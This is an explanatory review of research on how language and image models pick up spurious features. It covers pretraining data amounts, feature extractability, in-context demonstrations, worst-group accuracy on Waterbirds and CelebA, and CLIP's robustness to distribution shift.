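With fully ambiguous data, only RoBERTa-base showed a regular preference for grammar, and even it often used the surface feature. The preference therefore appeared between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining data. Models learned to detect the features with much less data. Most passed the single-feature tests, and only those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble, on two of the four grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pretraining was needed to learn which features matter, not to learn the features themselves.

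Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training examples to switch to grammar, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words each needed 100.

The evidence for the 30-billion-word figure is thin because it comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base. That model's pretraining data also included news and web text, while the other models were pretrained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, and the researchers allowed smaller architectures for the smaller text collections. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives more reason for caution. It reports on a competition to pretrain models on at most 100 million words, in which six of the test's 20 tasks were used. RoBERTa-base averaged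 −0.37 on them, and Llama 2, which was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), averaged −0.24. On the "-ing" task described above, they scored −0.95 and −0.77, close to a consistent preference for "the". In 2020, RoBERTa-base had usually preferred grammar when the alternative was "the".

The organisers had removed many examples to match the vocabulary of the small pretraining collection, and they warn against comparing their scores with earlier ones. They also left out sentence length, the surface feature that models are least likely to adopt. Still, a fixed threshold of pretraining text seems unlikely if filtering the examples can change the result this much. Architecture mattered too. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) lists the competition scores on a scale where 100 is a perfect preference for grammar. A modified BERT called ELC-BERT scored 47.2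 with 100 million words of pretraining and 29.4 with 10 million.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that when a model can detect both features, which one it uses depends on how easily it can extract each and how many counterexamples the fine-tuning data contains.

They measure ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's values to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, a classifier trains on everything sent so far and predicts the next block, and the sender pays only for what it failed to predict:

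MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier blocks)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label yᵢ of sentence xᵢ. A correct label given a probability of 50% adds 1 bit to the MDL, and one given 99% adds about 0.014 bits. An easy feature has a low MDL because the classifier becomes accurate after a few blocks. Two features can have very different MDLs even if the classifier eventually reaches 100% accuracy on both. The relative extractability of the core feature is MDL(spurious) / MDL(core), so a higher ratio means the core feature is easier to extract.

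Lovering and colleagues first tried this on a small network without pretraining that classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, its description length was 0.29 kilobits, about the same as the spurious feature's, and the network learned the right rule when 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, its description length was about 398 kilobits, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples formed a large part of the training data.

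They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of core and spurious features. In one, the core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a counterexample with only the spurious one.

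For each combination, the researchers found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

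This explains how BERT can encode who did what to whom and still fail on HANS, and it fits the slower progress on PAWS. But the two measurements aren't fully independent. To estimate the MDL of the core feature in real sentences, the researchers trained a classifier to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is very close to what the fine-tuned model has to learn. On the number sequences, this method gave similar estimates to a cleaner one. They also note that they haven't shown that making a feature easier to extract would cause a model to use it.

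The pattern also appears in image models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen on pairs of equally predictive image features. Their models usually relied more on the feature that a linear classifier could read out more easily before training. In some cases, a model relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was simpler. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

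*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a related form of description length to argue that the amount of training data can also change which rule a learner prefers. Suppose a rule based on the cow's shape has no exceptions but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the grass rule. The grass rule is wrong for 5% of photos, and recording which ones takes about 0.29 bits per photo in the training set. The shape rule therefore gives the shorter total description only when there are more than about 3,500 photos. If the data are fully ambiguous, the grass rule has no exceptions to record, so a learner that prefers short descriptions would keep it however many photos it saw.

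### Demonstrations that fit two rules

A prompt with a few solved examples is nearly always ambiguous. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They used two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations labelled only "1" or "0". In one experiment, every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" was a negative restaurant review. The model then labelled cases such as a positive restaurant review, which is "1" if the label means sentiment and "0" if it means topic.

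Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly preferred sentiment to other features, including length and the presence of words like "food". They showed no clear preference between toxicity and mentions of gender, religion or race, but this result is hard to interpret because a model that guesses also scores about 50% on each feature. On language inference and question answering, davinci tended to follow shallow features, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning.

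Si and colleagues also added an instruction telling the model which feature to use. The table shows the percentage of MNLI answers that followed an alternative feature instead of entailment, before and after they added an instruction to use that alternative.

| Alternative feature | davinci, no instruction | davinci, instructed | text-davinci-002, no instruction | text-davinci-002, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
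| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 85.7 | 28.7 | 70.7 |
| Government text or phone call | 89.1 | 78.9 | 39.5 | 80.8 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 63.4 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3 | 51.2 | 27.3 | 34.1 |
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 63.2 | 39.2 | 35.4 |

Instructions had little useful effect on davinci. They worked well on text-davinci-002 for genre and negation, but not for length or overlap. When the instruction was instead to use the standard feature, average use of that feature across inference, question answering and toxicity rose from 59.1% to 71.3% for text-davinci-002, but only from 39.5% to 41.1% for davinci.

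Counterexamples had less effect than one might expect. When half of the 16 demonstrations showed that the label meant overlap, text-davinci-002 followed overlap in 51.9% of cases, and davinci's figure hardly changed. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task, not by learning a rule from the examples. This would explain why text-davinci-002 returned to entailment, since its instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. It would also mean that its better choice of features doesn't show a general preference for meaning. Experiments with planted triggers show that models can still pick up unfamiliar cues from a prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) studies how they acquire and lose a preference for length this way.

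#### Syntax from eight examples

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, applied the design to grammar. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question, and in all eight demonstrations the main auxiliary verb is also the first one. In some test sentences, another auxiliary comes first, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question begins with "Haven't my zebras", but a model that moves the first auxiliary would begin with "Have".

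Most of the ten models did well on new sentences like those in the demonstrations but differed widely on sentences that separated the two rules. Size didn't explain the differences well. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on question formation, and two GPT-3.5 models beat GPT-3, although outside estimates put all three at the same size. Mueller and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to pretraining on program code, which has nested structures somewhat like those of grammar.

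That explanation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't isolate it well. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code, but the version tested had also received instruction tuning, and the researchers ran Llama 2 at reduced numerical precision. For the OpenAI models, the share of code in the training data is estimated or unknown. Code pretraining also gave no significant advantage on HANS.

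Written reasoning didn't reliably help. When the demonstrations spelled out the grammatical parts of each sentence, eight of the ten models got fewer HANS counterexamples right. GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58% and Llama 2 from 68% to 51%, while CodeLlama rose from 69% to 79%. Yuan and colleagues had found that written reasoning helped the chat version of Llama 2 70B on most of HANS, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the model version. On the grammar tasks, models that analysed the sentence more accurately in their written reasoning tended to choose the right rule (rank correlation of 0.71).

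### Chance, data diversity and a newer model

Two training runs with the same data and architecture can produce different rules. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models from scratch on question formation and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. With six layers, most runs nearly always moved the main auxiliary, but some nearly always moved the first one. With three layers, runs clustered around 70% accuracy. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found a similar division among 79 models that all had perfect accuracy on data like their training data. The average result over several runs can therefore differ from the result of every individual run.

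More diverse data can help even when every training example is ambiguous. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on sequences where the correct answer followed an abstract rule but also matched the usual role of each token, then reversed those roles in the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary kept following the rule. One plausible reason is that a larger vocabulary leaves more associations to memorise, which makes the general rule relatively easier to learn.

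Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used this design on a somewhat newer pretrained model in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples, each with two input numbers. In every example, the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. For the test input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule in 65.3% of tests and the second in the other 34.7%, so it had learned both rules and switched between them. The first number was written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the preference could be for a position or for a language.

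Stating the intended rule in the training prompts didn't reliably teach the model to follow it. When the researchers tested the model without the statement, it followed the intended rule in 54.2% of cases if that was the first rule and 51.6% if it was the second. These figures rose to 96.3% and 100% when the researchers also trained the model with a statement of the wrong rule and penalised it for predicting the training answer under that statement.

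Gao and colleagues also tested a less artificial case, in which the model chose among five diagnoses for a synthetic patient. Some training cases included an early suggestion that was correct 70% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of those in training, a far larger share of counterexamples than the 1% that was enough for most of the RoBERTa models, but the core feature was much harder here. The model's diagnoses from the symptoms alone were right about as often as the suggestions, so using both made sense. The penalty method raised accuracy with a wrong suggestion only to 45.2%.

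## Fine-tuning on biased images: model size and pretraining

In most real training sets, a spurious feature predicts the label in all but a few examples. A model can learn from these counterexamples, ignore them or memorise them one by one. Researchers usually use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, to test which of these happens when a model is larger or better pretrained.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

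The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one collection of photos and pasted onto landscapes from another. The model has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious feature is the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that 5% of the training images are counterexamples, meaning waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) count 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. If 5% are counterexamples, roughly 180 show a landbird on water.

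CelebA consists of real photos, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. It has 162,770 training images, including 1,387 of blond men. Blond men are its only small group, since the images of people who aren't blond are split almost evenly between men and women.

Researchers compare models by worst-group accuracy or worst-group error, which is 100% minus that accuracy. Both tests are in-support, meaning every test group also appears in training.

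### The dispute over model size

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) enlarged models until the models could fit every training image. Average accuracy improved, but worst-group accuracy fell. For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, and enlarged the classifier by giving it up to 10,000 random combinations of those features.

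Unlike in ordinary training, the loss (the quantity that training minimises) gave each of the four groups the same total weight, however few images the group had. In CelebA, each image of a blond man therefore had a weight of about 117, compared with just over 2 for an image of someone who wasn't blond.

The narrowest CelebA model had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while models that fit the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, a classifier with only 90 random features had the lowest error, 26.6%, and no classifier with zero training error did better than 42.4%. The large models failed most often on blond men and on waterbirds on land, although they had labelled every such image correctly in training. They had apparently memorised those images without learning anything that applied to new ones.

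#### Why a larger model might prefer the shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by proposing that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In the earlier example of 1,000 cow and camel photos, suppose there are 50 counterexamples and a model can identify the animal's shape correctly 90% of the time. A small model can't memorise, so it needs a general rule. With equal weight on each group, the grass rule is wrong on half of the total weight and the shape rule on only 10%, so the small model uses shape. A large model can reach zero error with either rule by memorising the exceptions. The grass rule has 50 exceptions and the shape rule has 100, so a large model that memorises as few examples as possible uses grass.

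Sagawa and colleagues formalise this for a linear classifier whose input has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Each training example has its own pattern of noise, so the classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on that pattern. Among all classifiers that fit the data with a fixed margin, training favours the one with the smallest squared weights. For a classifier that uses only one of the two features, these satisfy:

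- spurious feature only: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²
- core feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ²

Here n_min is the number of counterexamples, n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the noise features, and the γs are constants. The first quantity depends only on the counterexamples. The second grows with the whole dataset because a noisy core feature leaves exceptions in every group. When counterexamples are rare enough, the first quantity is smaller, which favors the spurious feature. The theorem then gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a large model, compared with less than a quarter for a small one under similar conditions.

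The theorem requires counterexamples to be at most about 1 in 2,000, much rarer than in Waterbirds, but simulations with 10% counterexamples showed the same pattern. The simulations also support the mechanism. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model had the best worst-group result. Large models also did best when all the groups were the same size.

As a remedy, the researchers discarded images at random until all four groups were the same size as the smallest, which left only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than that of the best small model trained on all the images.

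#### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Pham and colleagues studied how model size affects worst-group error when the groups are unknown and so can't be reweighted. They used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of BERT and several families of image networks, starting from either pretrained or random weights. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Models trained from scratch performed about the same at every size, while pretrained models improved steadily with size on Waterbirds and MNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, moving from a pretrained ResNet18 to a pretrained ResNet152 cut worst-group error by about 18%.

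Sagawa and colleagues had also tried ordinary training and found poor worst-group results at every size, so the two papers hardly conflict. The large models mainly lost the benefit of reweighting. Reweighting helps a small model because the model can't fit every training image, and the weights influence which errors it makes. A model that fits every training image has almost no errors left to weight. Sagawa and colleagues show that, in the linear case, such a model ends up as the same classifier with or without the weights.

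The papers also enlarged different things. Adding thousands of random combinations of fixed features makes memorising easier but doesn't help a classifier recognise birds. A larger pretrained network can supply better features, which in the cow example changes the rule the model learns. If the model identifies shapes correctly 99% of the time, it has to memorise only 10 exceptions to the shape rule, compared with 50 for the grass rule.

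Ordinary training still worked poorly with larger models. Pham and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on CelebA for their own models. Earlier work reached 84.6% and 88.3% with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group.

#### Balancing the classes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters and found that the effect of model size depended on class balancing. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for each waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 people who aren't blond for each blond one. Correcting this imbalance requires class labels but not group labels. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the researchers used a suitable balancing method, but without one, performance on that group stayed flat or fell as model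 size increased.

The gains reached 12 points for models that fit all of their training data and 40 points for models that did not. The 40-point gain came from BERT on MNLI, where the three labels are already equally common, so balancing did not contribute to it. This result agrees with Pham and colleagues' findings on the same dataset. Very small versions of BERT are probably also worse at language inference in general, which would explain part of the gain.

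The right balancing method depends on which class the rare groups are in. Discarding images of people who aren't blond helped on CelebA because it kept every blond man and made blond men a larger share of the data. Discarding landbirds hurt on Waterbirds because it also removed most of the landbirds on water. Showing the smaller class more often discards nothing, but worst-group accuracy collapsed in long training runs on CelebA, probably because the model saw the same few blond men so many times that it memorised them.

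| Training method | What grew | Worst-group accuracy as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each group | Small network or linear classifier | Fell |
| Equal-sized groups, surplus images discarded | Small network or linear classifier | Rose |
| Ordinary training | Networks trained from scratch | Little change |
| Ordinary training | Pretrained ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and BERT | Rose on Waterbirds and MNLI, little change on CelebA |
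| Suitably balanced classes | Pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 and BERT | Generally rose, by up to 12 points (40 on MNLI) |

LaBonte and colleagues misread the downward trend reported in 2020 as a result of ordinary training on unbalanced classes. The trend came from the reweighted loss, and the misreading makes the literature look more contradictory than it is. They also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes. Size then helped more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, every model improved, but larger ones still had no advantage.

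Some pretrained models do well after ordinary training. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on CelebA for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, far above the ResNet results. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), DeBERTa-v3-base, a successor to BERT, has a much higher worst-group accuracy on MNLI than BERT. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because the models differ in architecture and training as well as pretraining. Both also compare raw accuracy, which can rise simply because a model is better overall.

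### What pretraining can change

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use effective robustness to remove that advantage. Their results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases in that data.

#### The theorem

The rule starts from a result about logistic regression, which scores an input x as w·x and turns the score into a probability. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions, which together form a subspace W_ref. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init then ends at

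ŵ = w*_ref + proj(w_init)

where w*_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data, and proj keeps the part of w_init that is perpendicular to W_ref.

A logistic classifier with two inputs shows why. Let x₁ be the background of a photo (+1 for grass, −1 for sand) and x₂ the difference in lighting from normal daylight. All the fine-tuning photos show daylight, so x₂ is always 0. The labels are +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and predicting "cow" on grass and "camel" on sand is right for 90% of photos on each background. The best weight on the background is ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives a 90% probability of "cow" on grass. Each photo changes a weight in proportion to the corresponding input, so the lighting weight, w₂, never changes.

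A model that starts from (0, 0) therefore ends at (2.2, 0). Suppose that pretraining instead produced the weights (−1, 0.8), with grass counting against "cow". Fine-tuning moves them to (2.2, 0.8), erasing the pretrained weight on grass. The two models now give identical answers on every daylight photo, including the counterexamples. On a dark photo with grass and x₂ = −4, the first model scores 2.2 (cow) and the second scores 2.2 − 3.2 = −1 (camel). Pretraining therefore affects the answer only in the case that the fine-tuning data left open, and the resulting answer can be wrong.

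The theorem applies to fewer cases than the rule does. It assumes that the loss has a minimum, but there is none when some weights classify all the training data correctly, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further. This excludes tasks where a clean core feature determines every label, as well as the zero-error models that Sagawa and colleagues studied. The theorem also treats the features as fixed. In a real network, pretraining changes the features, and a clearer signal for the animal's shape would change the best weights on both shape and background. So the theorem can't show that pretraining won't reduce reliance on a spurious feature, and support for that claim depends on the experiments.

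#### Tinted and flipped ImageNet

The researchers made four altered versions of ImageNet. In the first, half of the training images had a tint specific to their class and the other half had a random tint, so the tint was a spurious feature with many counterexamples. All the test images had random tints. In the second, 500 classes were common in training and rare in the test, and the other 500 were the reverse. Both of these shifts are in-support. The other two are out-of-support. Their training images were normal, but the test images had random tints in one version and were upside down in the other.

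Two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, were fine-tuned in several ways and compared with the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on both out-of-support shifts and almost none on the in-support ones. The two tint experiments make the best comparison because the test images have the same kind of tint in both. Pretraining helped when tints were new to the model but not when the fine-tuning data had linked them to the labels.

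Changing the strength of the bias made little difference, except that pretraining gave some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare at this level that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolated better from the few there were. Very light fine-tuning of CLIP also preserved some robustness to the spurious tint, but accuracy was generally lower on both the ordinary and the shifted images.

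#### Natural shifts

The team next tested 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. The highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the re-creation of the original test set, was 1.80 points. On a test set of sketches, however, some models were far above the trend.

ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence about spurious features, since no one has identified a particular shortcut that it exposes, and its images may just be harder. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish each shifted test set from ImageNet and used it to split the test images into those that could have come from ImageNet (in-support) and those that could not (out-of-support). On sketches and artistic renditions of objects, pretraining helped much more with out-of-support images, even after a correction for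 difficulty. However, only 162 of about 51,000 sketches were in-support. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped with neither kind, although 8,080 of its 10,000 images were out-of-support.

A test on satellite photos can reveal both kinds of failure. Models learn to classify land use from images taken between 2002 and 2012, then are scored on images from 2016 and 2017 by their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. Pretraining raised effective robustness, and so did retraining the final layer with equal weight on each region. The two methods mostly corrected different images, and combining them corrected most of the images that either method corrected alone. These results are consistent with pretraining helping on the later years and reweighting helping on the neglected regions.

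#### Sixty-four photos

If pretraining supplies the ability to extrapolate, the fine-tuning data must be free of the bias but doesn't need to be large or varied. To test this on CelebA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photos of women and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour. They edited only the hair, so nothing else in the 64 images could predict the label.

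A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on the 64 images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, averaged over 64 random choices of images. It also generalized to men, although it had seen none in fine-tuning, and did so better than models trained from scratch on this kind of data. Those models became robust too, but were much less accurate even with many more images.

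CLIP may have had some of this robustness before fine-tuning. The researchers started it from the class names "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do the task to some extent, and 16 passes through 64 images in batches of 64 amount to only 16 updates. Training on a simpler set of 64 unedited images of women, half of them blond, also produced a robust model, though editing worked better. The experiment shows clearly that CLIP learns a bias from the full CelebA dataset that it doesn't learn from a small clean one, but it is less clear how much CLIP learned about hair from the 64 images.

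Pretraining can also introduce its own biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues on a model pretrained on ImageNet, which includes tennis balls as a class. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, the model was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in an image, unlike a model trained from scratch.

### The HANS gains

The HANS results seem to contradict the rule. Word overlap is a bias in the fine-tuning data, yet pretrained models did much better on HANS than BERT-base trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues traced the gain to rare counterexamples in MNLI, so the models did learn from the training data something that helped them resist the shortcut.

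Part of the disagreement comes from how robustness is measured. Tu and colleagues reported raw accuracy, and the pretrained models also scored 17 to 21 points higher on ordinary MNLI examples. Measuring effective robustness would require a trend fitted to many models trained from scratch, but they had only one such model, and it scored at chance on HANS. Their data therefore can't show whether RoBERTa-large does better on HANS than a model trained from scratch would at the same MNLI accuracy.

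A second answer, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is that the HANS gains resemble their exception with 90% tinted images. Tu and colleagues found that only about 0.2% of MNLI pairs have full overlap and no entailment. A shift towards such pairs is close to out-of-support, so pretraining can help a model extrapolate from the few it has seen, though the bias remains. This explanation is plausible and fits the improvement of pretrained models on Waterbirds, whose training set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

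But it makes the rule hard to refute. Whenever pretraining helps against a dataset bias, one can say that the counterexamples were rare enough to count as new. Rarity alone doesn't predict the results either. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, a smaller share than the 10% of randomly tinted images in the exception, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on CelebA. The absolute number of counterexamples (1,387 blond men in CelebA) or the difficulty of the core feature might matter more. A sharper version of the rule would need to specify in advance how rare counterexamples must be to count as new.

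When the counterexamples were removed from MNLI, most of the pretrained models fell to about chance on pairs like those in HANS, even though pretraining should be most likely to help with pairs that are nearly new to the model. The theorem suggests this happens because the remaining data still determine the weight on word overlap, and pretraining can supply only what the data don't determine. To help, pretraining would have to have already linked word order to entailment, and predicting hidden words apparently doesn't do that.

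Both sets of findings therefore suggest that whether a model keeps the shortcut depends largely on the fine-tuning data. They differ on whether learning more from a few counterexamples counts as reducing the bias. It does if the goal is fewer errors on HANS, but neither set gives much reason to expect a model to resist a bias that its training data never contradict.

### Later evidence

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on synthetic tasks in which the spurious correlation affected 10% or 90% of the data. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with DPO, which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO, which requires only a good or bad label for each answer. The models often did worse with the stronger correlation, though not always, so bias in the later data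 still affected them despite pretraining. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, but no method was best on every task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an audit of 194 models.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used a frozen language model to help image classifiers. One method aligned the image features with descriptions of the classes, and the other passed the features through a block of the language model. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land rose from 12.5% to only 18.2% with the first method and 20.2% with the second. On a version of CelebA in which nearly all the women in the training data were blond, accuracy on women who weren't blond rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the first method and 53.8% with the second.

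The larger gain came on a group that Gowda and colleagues describe as unseen in training, as the rule would suggest. A third test fits the rule less well. They gave each class of CIFAR-10 its own tint, which left no counterexamples and so plenty of room for outside knowledge to help. Accuracy rose only from 16.5% to 18.5%, where chance is 10%. This test is also indirect, because they added a language model instead of broadening the image pretraining.

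## CLIP on shifted images and unusual backgrounds

A model can pick up biases from its fine-tuning data, whatever it learned in pretraining. A zero-shot classifier isn't fine-tuned for its task, so its shortcuts have to come mainly from pretraining. The most studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. In training, the model gets a batch of images and captions and has to match them up. The loss that Crabbé and colleagues describe has two halves, one for each direction of matching. For image i, the half that looks for the right caption is:

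Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction. The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a scale that the model also learns. This contrastive loss is low only if the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. In zero-shot use, CLIP measures the same similarity between a photo and each class description and picks the closest. The formula doesn't distinguish an animal from its surroundings. If photos captioned "polar bear" usually show snow, the snow helps the model find the right caption, so using it lowers the loss.

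### Why CLIP changed opinion

Before CLIP, years of work on training algorithms had not improved robustness on ImageNet-V2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. CLIP lost only 6 points on ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022).

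The difference was much larger on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) lists scores of 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on the sketches for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Based on the trend for models trained on ImageNet, even a model that scores 68% on ImageNet would be expected to score only about 14% on the sketches. OpenAI's model also scored 69.2% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Broad pretraining seemed to have largely solved the problem of shifted images, which better algorithms had not done.

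One simple explanation was that CLIP had better labels, since about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested this by relabelling all of ImageNet with CLIP's predictions and training a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought no strong improvement on any measure.

### What made CLIP robust

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, captions in training, prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size based on earlier results, including those of Miller and colleagues, in which changing the number of training examples did not move models off the trend line.

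To test the role of captions, the researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet photos back to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained a CLIP model on the photos with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same photos with class labels. Both models followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

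The opposite experiment used YFCC-15M, 15 million Flickr photos that do make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from these photos without any text and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photos whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photos and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

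Prompts and the contrastive loss mattered little. More than a hundred variations in the prompts changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would, and contrastive methods applied to ImageNet photos gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the training distribution. The YFCC result is good evidence for this conclusion because the robustness persisted with nearly all of the language removed. The first captions experiment is less convincing because its best CLIP model got only 2.7% of the sketches right, so a difference would be hard to detect.

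The training distribution is also a broad explanation for the gains. Fang and colleagues attribute them to its diversity, but their experiments don't separate diversity from other properties of the images. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of images and text, including YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and LAION, a very large web collection. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six followed the same trend on ImageNet-V2.

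Mixing two data sources made CLIP less robust than training on the better source alone. When a model was trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, its robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source. A model trained on all 30 million images stayed on the same intermediate trend. This suggests that diversity in itself does not make CLIP robust, and that robustness to a particular shift depends on how large a share of the training data helps with that shift.

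These comparisons all use ImageNet as the reference test. Crabbé and colleagues point out that when YFCC is the reference instead, no model in an earlier comparison, including CLIP, is significantly more robust than the others.

### Training CLIP without the sketches

The web contains many drawings, so CLIP may have done well on sketches because it had seen similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION, and 35% of those that had nothing similar.

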